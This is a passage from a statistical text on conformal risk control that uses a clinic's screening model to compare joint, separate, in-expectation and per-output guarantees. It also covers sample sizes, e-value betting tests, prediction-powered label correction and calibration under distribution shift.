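Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead examines how much the chosen setting depends on any one example. Suppose the clinic has n + 1 patients. For each patient, it chooses a setting using the other n and records the loss on the patient left out. By exchangeability, the average of these n + 1 losses has the same expectation as the loss on a new patient.

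The clinic then compares this average with the average loss of a setting chosen from all n + 1 patients. Suppose the first average exceeds the second by at most β in expectation. If the second average is at most α − β in expectation, the expected loss on a new patient is at most α. For a monotone loss and the usual conformal rule, β is zero, which gives the original theorem.

For other losses, β depends on the shape of the risk curve. If the curve crosses the limit steeply and stays away from it elsewhere, removing one patient hardly changes the chosen setting, and β shrinks like 1/n. If the curve comes close to the limit in two distant places, removing one patient can switch the choice to a very different setting, and β may be large.

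Angelopoulos applied this to the error rate among answered cases, which can rise or fall as a model becomes more selective. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit, the estimated β was 0.006. Without any correction, the accuracy of the answered cases was just under 90%. Subtracting β from the limit brought it slightly above 90%. Learn then Test with δ = 0.10 was much more conservative, as one would expect from its stronger guarantee. (The printed bound on accuracy leaves out a division by the share of cases that the model answers. If it answers 70%, a β of 0.006 allows an excess error rate of 0.0086.)

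For the share of false pixels in outlines of polyps, β was about 0.00007 with 500 calibration images, so a correction would make no practical difference. These values are estimated by resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos has no proof that such estimates are high enough. A user who corrects by the estimate instead of D makes a much smaller correction but loses the finite-sample guarantee.

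The stability argument also covers several quantities at once, with a separate β for each. Angelopoulos used it to correct the average bias of a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The correction covered five overlapping groups at once, three defined by race and two by sex. With 1,000 calibration records, a linear correction removed nearly all of that bias in every group.

Five biases can all be close to zero because the correction has five adjustable coefficients. The clinic's problem is harder because its two limits conflict. To use the stability argument, the clinic would need a rule that keeps both average losses within their reduced limits when applied to data from all n + 1 patients.

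## Do the limits hold together or one by one?

Researchers often promise "simultaneous" control of several risks, but they mean different things by it. In Learn then Test, Angelopoulos and colleagues mean that the procedure rarely certifies a setting that breaks even one limit, while in MultiRisk, Joshi and colleagues mean that each expected loss stays within its own limit. The table lists four possible guarantees, using δ = 0.10 and the clinic's limits of 10% on wrong answers and 20% on referrals.

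| Promise | Formula | What it means for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guarantee | P( R_l(λ̂) ≤ α_l for every l ) ≥ 1 − δ | At most 10% of calibration sets lead to thresholds that break either limit |
| Separate guarantees | P( R_l(λ̂) ≤ α_l ) ≥ 1 − δ_l, for each l | At most 10% of calibration sets lead to too many wrong answers, and at most 10% to too many referrals |
| Guarantees in expectation | E[ L_l(λ̂) ] ≤ α_l, for each l | Averaged over calibration sets, a new patient gets a wrong answer with probability at most 10% and a referral with probability at most 20% |
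| Per-output guarantee | E[ max_l L_l(λ̂) ] ≤ α | Averaged over calibration sets, a new patient gets either a wrong answer or a referral with probability at most α |

The joint and separate guarantees differ only in whether "for every l" is inside the probability (joint) or outside it (separate). The placement isn't a reliable sign, because Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues write it outside and add "simultaneously" to show that they mean a joint guarantee.

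The per-output guarantee is measured over patients rather than calibration sets. In the clinic's calibration data, the model gave 60 wrong answers and 150 referrals for 1,000 patients. No patient got both, so 21% got one or the other. When failures can overlap, the share of outputs with at least one failure is between the largest single risk and the sum of the risks. For ten kinds of failure that each affect 5% of outputs, that share could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

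The largest loss on each example is an ordinary loss, so the methods for a single limit apply to it. But the clinic shouldn't rely on this limit alone. Widening the band of referred scores turns wrong answers and some right answers into referrals, which all count as failures. The failure rate can only rise, so the clinic would minimize it by referring nobody.

### How separate failures add up

Suppose ten hospitals each tune a threshold on their own patients, and each has a 5% chance of exceeding its error limit. Their samples are independent, so the chance that at least one hospital exceeds its limit is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

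Without independence, we can still add up the separate probabilities, as in the proof of Bonferroni's rule. This gives the union bound:

P( R_l(λ̂) > α_l for at least one l ) ≤ δ_1 + … + δ_m.

If ten guarantees each fail with probability at most 5%, the probability that at least one fails is at most 50%. That probability reaches 50% when each guarantee fails exactly 5% of the time and no two fail on the same calibration set. If each fails 5% of the time but all ten always fail together, it is 5%.

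If 1,000 operators each have ten limits, and each limit is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of being broken, we would expect up to 500 broken limits in total. With only separate guarantees, we can't know whether 500 operators have one broken limit each or 50 operators have ten.

### When one decision is enough

The maximum p-value rule avoids this addition because it makes a single decision about a fixed setting. The calibration data don't affect which limits the setting breaks. A setting that breaks a limit is therefore accepted only if it passes the test for that limit, which happens with probability at most δ.

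Testing each limit at 5% is no longer enough if the clinic publishes a verdict for each limit. Suppose a setting just exceeds each of ten limits. If the tests are independent, the setting has practically no chance of passing all ten, but there is about a 40% chance that the clinic wrongly reports at least one limit as met. An insurer that reads only that verdict would be relying on a false statement, even if the clinic never deploys the setting.

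Confidence bounds have the same problem. For 60 wrong answers and 150 referrals, Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.10 gives upper bounds of 9.4% and 18.4%. Each bound is correct for at least 90% of calibration sets, but we can be sure that both are correct for only 80% of them. A single decision about the limits of 10% and 20%, which the clinic fixed beforehand, still has a failure probability of at most 10%.

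Tuning a separate parameter for each limit, as the ten hospitals do, makes the setting depend on the data. One sample may push the first parameter too far and another may push the second too far, so the chances of failure add up.

The joint guarantee needs no correction if a single parameter controls every risk and every risk falls as that parameter grows. As with conformal risk control, the clinic can find the referral band width that each limit requires and deploy the widest, but here it finds each width with a method that has failure probability δ. If the deployed band breaks any limit, the width found for the most demanding limit, the one that truly needs the widest band, must have been too small. This happens with probability at most δ, so all the limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

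### Seldonian algorithms

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a framework for training models under constraints that the user chooses. They named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user gives each constraint its own failure probability, and a Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

P( R_l(λ̂) ≤ α_l ) ≥ 1 − δ_l, for each l.

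Here λ̂ can be a whole trained model, not just a pair of thresholds. According to the paper's supplement, the definition provides only a separate guarantee for each constraint, because "for each" is outside the probability, but a user who needs several constraints to hold together can encode them as one. For example, the user could require the largest excess, max_l (R_l − α_l), to be at most zero.

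The basic algorithm gives a stronger guarantee than the definition requires. UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial on the framework, describes these steps:

1. Divide the data into candidate data and safety data.
2. Use the candidate data to find one model that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test.
3. On the safety data, calculate an upper confidence bound for each constraint, at that constraint's own level δ_l.
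4. Return the model if every bound is within its limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The algorithm makes a single yes-or-no decision about a model chosen without the safety data. A model that breaks constraint l passes with probability at most δ_l. The chance of returning a model that breaks any constraint is therefore at most the largest δ_l, not their sum.

The code example in UMass' *Coding Environment Setup* shows the difference. It has two constraints, each with δ_l = 0.1. One requires a mean squared error below 2.0 and the other requires it to be above 1.25, so no model can break both. An algorithm that only satisfied the definition could return a model with an error of 2.1 for 10% of data sets and one with an error of 1.2 for another 10%, breaking a constraint 20% of the time. The four steps above limit the chance of breaking any constraint to 10%.

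The 10% is approximate because the tutorial's bounds, which use Student's t-distribution, assume that the average loss is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions quasi-Seldonian.

The Seldonian fairness experiment used entrance exam scores from 43,303 Brazilian students to predict whether each student's grade average would be above 3.0. According to the tutorial website Seldonian ML, the researchers applied five definitions of fairness between men and women separately, each with δ = 0.05. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced every definition, while two existing fairness methods each violated at least one. Because each definition was tested separately, the results don't show that a single model can satisfy all five at once.

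The clinic can also give each limit its own level. For instance, it could test the limit on missed diseases at 1% and the others at 10%, and certify a setting only if it passes every test. A setting that misses too many diseases would pass with probability at most 1%, and one that breaks any limit with probability at most 10%. This also works in fixed-sequence testing, where the usual proof applies to each limit separately.

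### Dividing δ between the limits

If the clinic needs separate verdicts, bounds or parameters, it can still get a joint guarantee by choosing levels that add up to δ:

δ_1 + … + δ_m = δ.

By the union bound, the chance that any of the guarantees fails is then at most δ. For ten limits and δ = 5%, an equal division gives each limit 0.5%. If the clinic knew that the failures were independent, it could raise this only to 0.512%.

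The correction widens the margin by a smaller factor than it reduces δ. With 1,000 patients, a tenfold reduction in δ, from 5% to 0.5%, raises Hoeffding's margin from 3.9 to 5.1 percentage points. Halving δ from 10% to 5% raises the clinic's two upper bounds from 9.4% to 9.9% and from 18.4% to 18.9%.

The shares don't have to be equal, but the clinic must fix them before it sees the results. It might give a small share to the limit that would do the most harm if broken, or a large share to the limit with the least data. For example, if one hospital has 900 calibration patients and another has 100, and the two divide δ = 0.10 between them, the limit for the smaller group might get the larger share.

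| Shares of δ, large and small hospital | Margin, 900 patients | Margin, 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 4.1 points | 12.2 points |
| 0.01 and 0.09 | 5.1 points | 11.0 points |

The unequal division narrows the small hospital's margin by slightly more than it widens the large hospital's. The effect is small because Hoeffding's margin grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 1/δ_l. For the same reason, giving one important limit extra protection widens its margin only slightly.

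### Two thresholds in succession

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tunes two thresholds for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If the model's confidence reaches the upper threshold, it stops and answers, possibly too early. If its confidence is at or below the lower threshold, it gives up. The lower threshold rises as the model writes more, so the model has to become more confident to continue.

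R_1 is the probability that the model stops at the upper threshold with a wrong answer. R_2 measures how often it gives up on questions it could have solved, and its loss is larger if the model would have had the right answer at more of the remaining steps.

One version of the method limits the sum R_1 + R_2. A question can stop at only one of the thresholds, so the sum of its two losses equals the larger one. This is a per-output guarantee, except that Wang and colleagues state it with high probability rather than in expectation.

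Another version gives each risk its own limit. Wang and colleagues first choose the upper threshold with a confidence bound, then treat it as fixed and choose the lower one the same way. They say this works as well in practice as testing all pairs of thresholds, though "with some loss of theoretical rigor".

Even if both steps are valid at level δ, the union bound guarantees only that the probability of at least one limit failing is at most 2δ. Wang and colleagues also argue that the second step controls R_2 because they have already chosen the upper threshold, but they chose it using the same validation questions, which leaves a gap in the argument. Using fresh questions for the second step would close the gap, and running each step at level δ/2 would then give a joint guarantee at level δ. They could also use Learn then Test to make one decision about each pair of thresholds, which would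 require a correction for the number of pairs but not for the two limits.

The method can also choose among several measures of confidence. Wang and colleagues note in an appendix that their bound applies to one fixed candidate and that a search could use a smaller δ, but their experiments don't make this correction. With four measures, each valid on its own at level δ, picking the most efficient one could raise the failure probability to 4δ.

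Adding the lower threshold could break the guarantee for the upper one, depending on how the error rate is defined. Suppose the model stops at the upper threshold on 80 of 100 questions and gets 72 right and 8 wrong. With the lower threshold added, it gives up on 32 of the questions it would have got right and one it would have got wrong. The error rate among questions where it stops at the upper threshold then rises from 10% (8 of 80) to about 15% (7 of 47), but those errors fall from 8% to 7% of all 100 questions.

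| Error rate at the upper threshold | Upper threshold only | Both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions | 8/100 = 8% | 7/100 = 7% |
| Share of answered questions | 8/80 = 10% | 7/47 = 15% |

The appendix uses the share of answered questions, which can rise. The main text averages the loss over all questions. Adding a lower threshold can only reduce that average, because it removes some answers and leaves the others unchanged. The appendix's concern therefore doesn't apply to R_1 as the main text defines it.

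In their main test of risk control, Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on 1,011 questions from the AIME mathematics competition. They made 40 random splits, each with 50 validation questions. With the confidence bound, the test risks stayed below their limits, whereas many individual runs exceeded them without it. The paper plots the two risks separately, so the results don't show how often a run kept both within their limits. When the researchers used both thresholds together, they measured accuracy and how much text the model wrote, but not whether both limits held.

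The missing corrections probably did little harm in this test because the margin was already very wide. With 50 questions and δ = 0.10, Hoeffding's margin is 15 percentage points. Halving δ for the two thresholds would raise it to only 17 points.

### What guarantees in expectation leave open

Keeping every expected loss within its limit doesn't bound the chance that some risk exceeds its limit. Suppose the clinic tosses a coin to choose between two settings. Under one, 20% of patients get a wrong answer and none get a referral. Under the other, 40% get a referral and none get a wrong answer. The expected losses are 10% and 20%, equal to the clinic's limits, but whichever setting the clinic uses, one of the risks is twice its limit.

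If the clinic instead tossed the coin again for each patient, its true risks would be 10% and 20%, and it would meet both limits. A guarantee in expectation is the same in both situations, because it averages over clinics as well as patients.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares the high-probability bounds of Seldonian algorithms with expected-value bounds, which it describes as tighter on average but open to "occasional constraint violations". It is right about the trade-off, but "occasional" is too mild. In the earlier example with a single error limit, the conformal risk control rule exceeded the 10% error rate for 48% of calibration sets, and in the coin example a limit is broken for every calibration set.

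Markov's inequality does give some protection against large excesses. If the losses are never negative and the expected loss is at most α_l, then for any c > 0,

P( R_l(λ̂) ≥ cα_l ) ≤ 1/c.

At c = 1 this bound rules nothing out. At c = 2, a risk is at least double its limit for at most half of all calibration sets, and in the coin example it is exactly half. For m limits, the union bound puts the share of calibration sets where any risk is at least c times its limit at no more than m/c. Bringing this down to 10% for the clinic's two limits would require c = 20, but 20 times a 10% limit is 200%, which no error rate can reach.

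The inequality is more useful for very small limits. If the expected rate of some serious harm is at most 0.1%, the true rate reaches 2% for at most one calibration set in 20. The clinic could also get a joint guarantee at δ = 0.10 by multiplying both its limits by δ/2 before using a rule that controls the expected losses. But its limits would then be 0.5% on wrong answers and 1% on referrals, which few models could meet.

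### Who needs which promise?

Separate guarantees suit people who each care about one limit. For example, the doctors who see referred patients care about the number of referrals, while an insurer that pays for missed diseases cares about how many are missed. Neither loses anything directly when the other's limit fails, so each can choose its own failure probability. If the clinic has to divide δ between the two limits to give a joint guarantee, both get wider margins for the sake of protection they don't need.

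The clinic's director is responsible for every limit and so needs the joint guarantee. If ten people each accept a 5% chance that their own limit is violated, the director could face a 50% chance that at least one is. If the only decision is whether to deploy one setting, the same tests can give each person a guarantee at their own δ_l and the director a joint guarantee at the largest δ_l.

Guarantees in expectation make more sense for a company that calibrates at hundreds of sites and bears the total cost of the errors than for a hospital that calibrates once. Only the company can offset a bad result at one site against good results elsewhere.

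A per-output guarantee measures whether anything goes wrong in a single case, which may be what a patient cares about most. But with losses of 0 or 1, an unnecessary referral counts the same as a missed disease. The guarantee works better when it covers failures of similar severity and the most serious failures have a separate, stricter limit.

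## How much calibration data do extra limits and settings cost?

Each extra limit is another test that a good pair of thresholds can fail by bad luck. Extra limits don't require a lower δ, but the clinic has to label more patients to keep such failures rare. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is always large enough.

### Extra limits

Suppose each true risk for a pair of thresholds is at least g below its limit. The clinic wants this pair to pass with probability at least 1 − β, where β is the highest chance of missing a good pair that the clinic will accept.

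1. Under Hoeffding's formula, the pair passes limit l if its score is at least t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) below α_l.
2. The true risk is at least g below α_l, so the pair can fail only if its score exceeds the true risk by more than g − t.
3. If g is larger than t, Hoeffding's inequality, now applied to scores that come out too high, limits the probability of this to exp(−2n(g − t)²).
4. By the union bound, the pair fails at least one of the m tests with probability at most m·exp(−2n(g − t)²).

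Requiring the last expression to be at most β and solving for n gives

n ≥ ( √ln(1/δ) + √ln(m/β) )² / (2g²).

With g = 0.05 and δ = β = 0.10, calibration requires about 1,840 patients for one limit, 2,680 for ten and 3,440 for a hundred.

In the formula, m appears next to β but not next to δ, so adding limits reduces power without affecting validity. If the clinic tests ten limits on only 1,840 patients, it still certifies a bad pair at most 10% of the time. But the formula no longer guarantees any chance that a good pair will pass, because a 10% chance of a miss on each of the ten limits adds up to 100%.

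Only the limits that a pair comes close to breaking add much to the chance of failure. With 1,840 patients, a limit that the pair meets by ten points instead of five adds about one in a billion.

### Extra settings

When the clinic searches K pairs with Bonferroni's rule, it tests each pair at level δ/K, so ln(1/δ) in the formula becomes ln(K/δ). The table uses the same g, δ and β as before.

| Settings tried | 1 limit | 10 limits | 100 limits |
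|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,840 | 2,680 | 3,440 |
| 100 | 3,440 | 4,560 | 5,530 |
| 10,000 | 4,820 | 6,140 | 7,250 |

Because δ equals β here, a hundred settings require exactly as many patients as a hundred limits. A further hundredfold increase in the number of settings requires only about 1,400 more patients.

A fixed sequence tests every pair at the full δ, so if the good pair comes first, the top row applies however long the list is. If it comes in place j, all the pairs before it have to pass too. If they also have gaps of at least g, ln(m/β) becomes ln(jm/β). With one limit and a good pair in 100th place, the formula gives 3,440 patients, the same as Bonferroni's rule over 100 settings. The number actually needed is usually lower, because neighbouring pairs tend to pass together and a sensible order puts the pairs with the largest gaps first. But if a bad pair comes earlier in the sequence,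 extra data can't help, because having more patients makes that pair more likely to fail and end the test.

### The gap matters most

The required sample size is proportional to 1/g², where g is the gap. For one setting and one limit, a gap of ten points requires about 460 patients, five points 1,840, two points 11,500 and one point 46,100. Halving the gap quadruples the required sample, while going from one setting to a million multiplies it by only 3.3.

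A wider search can reduce the number of patients needed. With a single pair that has a gap of four points, the clinic needs 2,880 patients. If searching 100 pairs finds one with a gap of six points, it needs only 2,390, even with Bonferroni's correction.

The gap can't be larger than the limit, so very strict limits require a lot of data. Suppose the clinic allows serious harm in at most 0.1% of cases. Even if it observes no harm, the exact binomial p-value after n patients is 0.999^n, which falls to 0.10 only at about 2,300 patients. (With Hoeffding's p-value, it would take 1.15 million.) Searching 100 settings with Bonferroni's rule raises the minimum to about 6,900.

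Even 2,300 patients is an optimistic estimate. A setting with a true harm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 32% chance of causing no harms among that many patients. The clinic would need about 20,000 patients for that setting to pass 90% of the time.

### What tighter p-values save

The sample-size formula overestimates how many patients are needed because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, a conservative bound, for both the p-value and the chance of passing. If the limit is 10% and the true error rate is 5%, the formula gives 1,840 patients for 90% power, but Hoeffding's test needs about 730 and the exact binomial test about 190.

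| Case, with 10% limits and true risks of 5% | Hoeffding formula | Exact binomial test |
|---|---|---|
| One setting, one limit | 1,840 | 190 |
| One setting, ten limits | 2,680 | 350 |
| 100 settings with Bonferroni, one limit | 3,440 | 550 |

The binomial test needs far fewer patients in every case, but extra limits and settings increase its sample size by a larger proportion. Searching 100 settings nearly triples the sample for the binomial test and nearly doubles it under the Hoeffding formula. The binomial test's advantage is smaller when the limit is near 50%, where a binary loss varies the most. With a limit of 50% and a true risk of 45%, it needs about 650 patients.

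Some limits can be tested without labels. Whether the model refers an image depends only on its score, so the clinic can test the referral limit on images that no doctor has examined. With 10,000 of these, Hoeffding's margin for referrals shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.1. Limits on computing time or answer length don't need labels either. The combined p-value stays valid even when the separate p-values come from different samples.

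### When the certified set is empty

If no pair passes, the limits may be incompatible, the model may be too weak, or there may be too little data. The clinic can rule out some of these causes before it calibrates, most simply by checking whether a pair with no failures would pass. Even with no failures, 2,000 patients are too few to certify a 0.1% limit at δ = 0.10.

A better check uses the data the clinic set aside for choosing the order of its tests. Suppose the best pair on those data gives 8% wrong answers and 18% referrals, each two percentage points below its limit. With 1,000 calibration patients, the exact binomial tests would pass such a pair only about half the time, even if the clinic tested no others, so an empty result would be weak evidence against the model. To pass such a pair 90% of the time, the clinic needs about 2,650 patients, or about 1,350 labelled ones if it tests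 the referral limit on plenty of unlabelled images.

After an empty result, the clinic may study the calibration scores freely, provided it doesn't use them to certify anything. It can, for example, reverse the tests to look for evidence that each pair breaks a limit. It needs such evidence for every pair before concluding that no pair on its list is good.

If a good pair exists, the conclusion is wrong only when the reversed test rejects that pair, so the clinic no longer has to correct for the number of pairs. But a pair is bad if it breaks any one limit, so the clinic now has to divide the allowed error probability by the number of limits. With 1,000 patients and a 10% chance of error, the clinic tests each of the two limits at 5%. A pair then counts as bad if it gave at least 117 wrong answers or at least 222 referrals.

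If every pair is bad by this standard, more patients won't help. To look for the cause, the clinic can work out what a perfect referral rule, one that refers only the cases the model would get wrong, would achieve. A model that is wrong on 35% of all images would still have to refer 25% of them to bring wrong answers down to 10%. That exceeds the 20% referral limit, so the clinic needs a more accurate model or looser limits. If the model is wrong on only 15%, perfect referral would take just 5%, so the score probably doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. If a quarter of the images are too blurred for anyone to read and have to go to a doctor, no model can meet the referral limit.

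If some pairs are neither certified nor shown to be bad, the data don't settle the matter, and a larger sample might.

The clinic can't simply loosen the limits and test again on the same patients, but it can write down a sequence of limits in advance, such as 14% wrong answers and 28% referrals, then 12% and 24%, then 10% and 20%. It tests each pair against the loosest limits first and stops at the first failure. By the fixed-sequence argument, this uses no extra δ, so a clinic that certifies nothing at 10% and 20% may still validly certify a pair at 12% and 24%.

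### Adding patients until the evidence is enough

Labelling more patients and recomputing the p-value isn't safe either. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an analyst who recomputes it after every patient and stops once it falls to δ. If a setting's risk is exactly at its limit, the chance of falsely certifying it approaches one as the data accumulate.

E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose mean is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, by Markov's inequality, it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, so the clinic can certify a setting when its e-value is at least 1/δ. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) compares this to roulette, where the wheel isn't fair if a player makes money on average.

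The product of independent e-values is an e-value, and so is the average of any e-values, even dependent ones. Neither rule holds for p-values. In an example by Farzaneh and Simeone, two laboratories obtain e-values of 7.3 and 8.7. At δ = 0.05 the threshold is 20, so neither result is enough alone, but their product, about 63.5, exceeds the threshold.

An e-process is a sequence of e-values, updated as data arrive, that remains valid no matter when the user stops. The gambler's capital from the earlier betting test is an e-process. Ville's inequality bounds the chance that this capital ever reaches 1/δ, and the bound holds however often the clinic checks the data.

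Suppose the limit is 10% and the gambler always stakes ν = 0.5. A right answer multiplies the capital by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. At δ = 0.10, the clinic certifies the setting when the capital reaches 10. That takes 48 right answers if none are wrong, and about 12 more for each wrong one.

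If the true error rate is 5%, the capital reaches 10 after about 140 patients on average, while the binomial test needs 190 for 90% power. The clinic can stop early, but the number of patients varies a lot, and roughly one run in ten takes more than 260.

### Adaptive Learn then Test

Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, use e-processes to decide which settings to test next as well as when to stop:

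1. Give every setting a capital of 1.
2. In each round, choose one or more settings to test, using any of the results so far.
3. Run these settings on new cases and update their capital. The rest keep theirs.
4. Turn each setting's highest capital so far into a p-value by taking its reciprocal, and apply a procedure that controls the familywise error rate. With Bonferroni's rule, a setting passes once its capital has reached K/δ.
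5. Stop when enough settings have passed or the budget runs out.

A common choice for step 2 is the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε it picks the uncertified setting with the most capital, and otherwise it picks an uncertified setting at random. A poor rule can slow the search but can't invalidate a certificate.

Farzaneh and Simeone leave the combination with several limits for future work, but the basic step is simple. The clinic can keep a separate capital for each limit and certify a setting once each capital has reached K/δ. As with p-values, adding limits doesn't change δ.

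How much this saves depends on whether the main expense is labeling data or testing each setting. The clinic runs its model once per image, and a single label then scores all 30 pairs of thresholds. Concentrating on the promising pairs therefore saves no labels, and the clinic benefits only from stopping early. Testing 30 pairs also raises the target capital from 10 to 300, and a pair with 5% errors needs about 350 patients on average to reach that. The full method suits problems where every setting needs its own trial, such as testing control policies on a robot or prompts on a language model that charges by the token.

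Zecchin and colleagues tried adaptive Learn then Test on choosing prompts and policies for reinforcement learning. They report that it performed as well as Learn then Test with a fraction of the testing rounds.

Farzaneh and Simeone tested 20 configurations of a program that allocates radio capacity among phone users. They simulated one configuration per round for up to 2,000 rounds and averaged the results over 200 runs. The limit on mean delay was 10 milliseconds, with δ = 0.10. Under familywise control, the greedy rule with ε = 0.25 needed about 335 rounds to certify half as many good configurations as random selection had certified by the end. When they controlled the false discovery rate instead, it needed about 150 rounds.

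The greedy rule found good configurations sooner than random selection and ended with more of them, but these results don't show that the method was six or thirteen times faster. The 2,000 rounds are how long random selection took to reach its final result, not half of that result. The baseline was the same betting test with random selection, rather than Learn then Test with a sharp p-value on a fixed sample.

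### Correcting cheap automatic labels

Another way to save labels is to let a second model supply most of them. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano do this in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), using a small set of true labels to correct the automatic ones. Let L_i be the loss on case i according to the true label, and L̃_i the loss according to the automatic label. With n labelled cases and N unlabelled ones, the estimated risk is

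(average of L̃ over the N unlabelled cases) + (average of L − L̃ over the n labelled cases).

Both sets come from the same distribution, so the mean of L̃ is the same in each and cancels out. The estimate is therefore correct on average, no matter how poor the automatic labels are.

Suppose the clinic has 10,000 unlabelled images, and the automatic labels imply that its screening model is wrong on 5.2% of them. On another 500 images with true labels, the model makes 35 errors. The automatic labels catch 20 of these, miss 15, and wrongly mark 5 correct answers as errors. They therefore undercount errors by (15 − 5)/500, or 2 percentage points, and adding this to 5.2% gives an estimate of 7.2%. Pooling the true and automatic labels for all 10,500 images without this correction would give 5.3%. Einbinder and colleagues warn that this kind of mistake can make calibration invalid.

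Good automatic labels reduce the variance, which is

Var(L̃)/N + Var(L − L̃)/n.

In the example, the estimate is about as precise as one from 775 true labels. If the automatic labels had instead missed 25 errors and wrongly flagged 15 right answers, the correction would still be 2 points, but the estimate would be less precise than one from the 500 true labels alone. For a binary loss and a large N, the method helps roughly when the automatic and true labels disagree about the loss less often than the screening model makes errors. This condition is hard to meet when failures are rare. If the screening model fails on 1% of cases, the method helps only if the automatic labels misjudge the loss on less than about 1% of cases.

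A finite-sample test must also allow for the wider range of the corrected losses, which can lie between −1 and 2. With a 10% limit, this lowers the largest safe stake in the betting test from 1.11 to 0.53. Einbinder and colleagues developed a separate procedure for binary losses to recover some of the lost power. In their experiments on classifying images with few labelled examples, the method made calibration less conservative and less variable, especially when the automatic labels were reasonably accurate. On a second task, it let a language model stop reading a text earlier without breaking the guarantee.

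Farzaneh and Simeone report a much larger reduction in the true labels needed for the radio program, this time with a limit of 30% on how often the delay exceeded 10 milliseconds. Of the 20 configurations, 16 met this limit. With 80 true labels, the corrected method certified 94% of those 16 on average, compared with 59% for the method that used true labels alone. With 400, the corrected method certified nearly all of them, while the other method certified fewer than 80% even with 2,000.

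These figures are close to a best case, because the researchers simulated the automatic labels from the true risk, which isn't available to a real labelling model. After correction, each observation was 10% of the true loss plus 90% of the true risk. For a configuration with a risk of 25%, every observation was therefore either 0.225 or 0.325. Both values are close to the true risk and near or below the limit.

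The user rarely knows beforehand how good the automatic labels are. A later version by Park and colleagues, which Farzaneh and Simeone also describe, runs several betting tests side by side, each relying on the automatic labels to a different degree, and gives more weight to the tests that have gained the most. According to the monograph, this is guaranteed to do at least as well as using true labels alone. The theorem behind this claim covers only the expected number of labels as δ approaches zero, and it requires good betting strategies. At δ = 0.10 with a few hundred labels, the method could still do slightly worse than using true labels alone.

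All of this assumes the clinic already has a labelling model. If it doesn't, some of the true labels have to go into training one, which leaves fewer for the correction, as *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) points out.

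## What does the guarantee say about a deployed system?

Suppose the clinic has certified a pair of thresholds on 1,000 calibration patients, with limits of 10% on wrong answers and 20% on referrals and δ = 0.10. It could state its certificate in plain words like this:

> We fixed the limits, δ, the list of threshold pairs and the test before we looked at the calibration data. If our future patients are independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration patients, at most 10% of the calibration samples we might have drawn would lead our procedure to certify a pair that breaks a limit.

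Both limits apply to long-run rates, so one bad month doesn't contradict the certificate. A pair with a true error rate of exactly 10% meets the error limit but still gives more than 20 wrong answers in about 44% of batches of 200 patients. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that when a guarantee holds in expectation, the error rate on one test set can likewise exceed the limit.

### When the patients change

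A year later the clinic may have a new scanner or older patients, in which case the certificate no longer applies. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Suppose 5% of patients now come through a new scanner and the model gets all of them wrong. The distance is at most 5%, so an error rate of 8% can rise to at most 13%, and here it rises to 12.6%.

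The clinic could prepare for a distance of 3% by testing against limits of 7% and 17%. But it has no practical way to measure the distance between two distributions of whole images, so the 3% would be a guess.

Reweighting can correct for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its label doesn't. Suppose 20% of the calibration patients are over 70, and the clinic wants to use its thresholds at a second site where half of them are. If the sites differ only in this respect, each older patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each younger one a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Say the model was wrong for 24 of the 200 older patients and 36 of the 800 younger ones. Its score then rises from 6% to

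(24 × 2.5 + 36 × 0.625)/1,000 = 8.25%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use such weights to extend conformal risk control to a known covariate shift.

The weighted losses are no longer 0 or 1, so the exact binomial test doesn't apply to them. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) avoids this problem with rejection sampling, which keeps each calibration example with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, b. Of n examples, n/b remain on average. The clinic would keep all 200 older patients and about 200 of the younger ones, with about 33 errors among these roughly 400 patients. The p-value is then about 0.14, so a pair that passed at the first site with a p-value of 0.0000044 fails at the second. With 2,500 calibration patients, about 1,000 would remain, and the pair would pass with 83 errors among them.

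The number of usable patients falls quickly when the calibration data contain few of the relevant ones. If only 1% of the calibration patients were over 70, b would be 50 and about 20 patients would remain, too few to certify a 10% limit even with no errors. Truncating the largest weights makes the estimate less variable but generally adds bias, according to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*.

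### When nobody knows the weights

Researchers usually estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. An input's weight is proportional to the classifier's odds that the input came from deployment. This needs no labels for the deployment inputs, but the estimate can be wrong. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) gives the estimate a separate failure probability, δ_w, so the final bound holds with probability 1 − δ − δ_w. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) tested estimated weights on three simulated shifts, and the risks stayed controlled. Those shifts were smooth functions of a few inputs, which probably made them easy to estimate.

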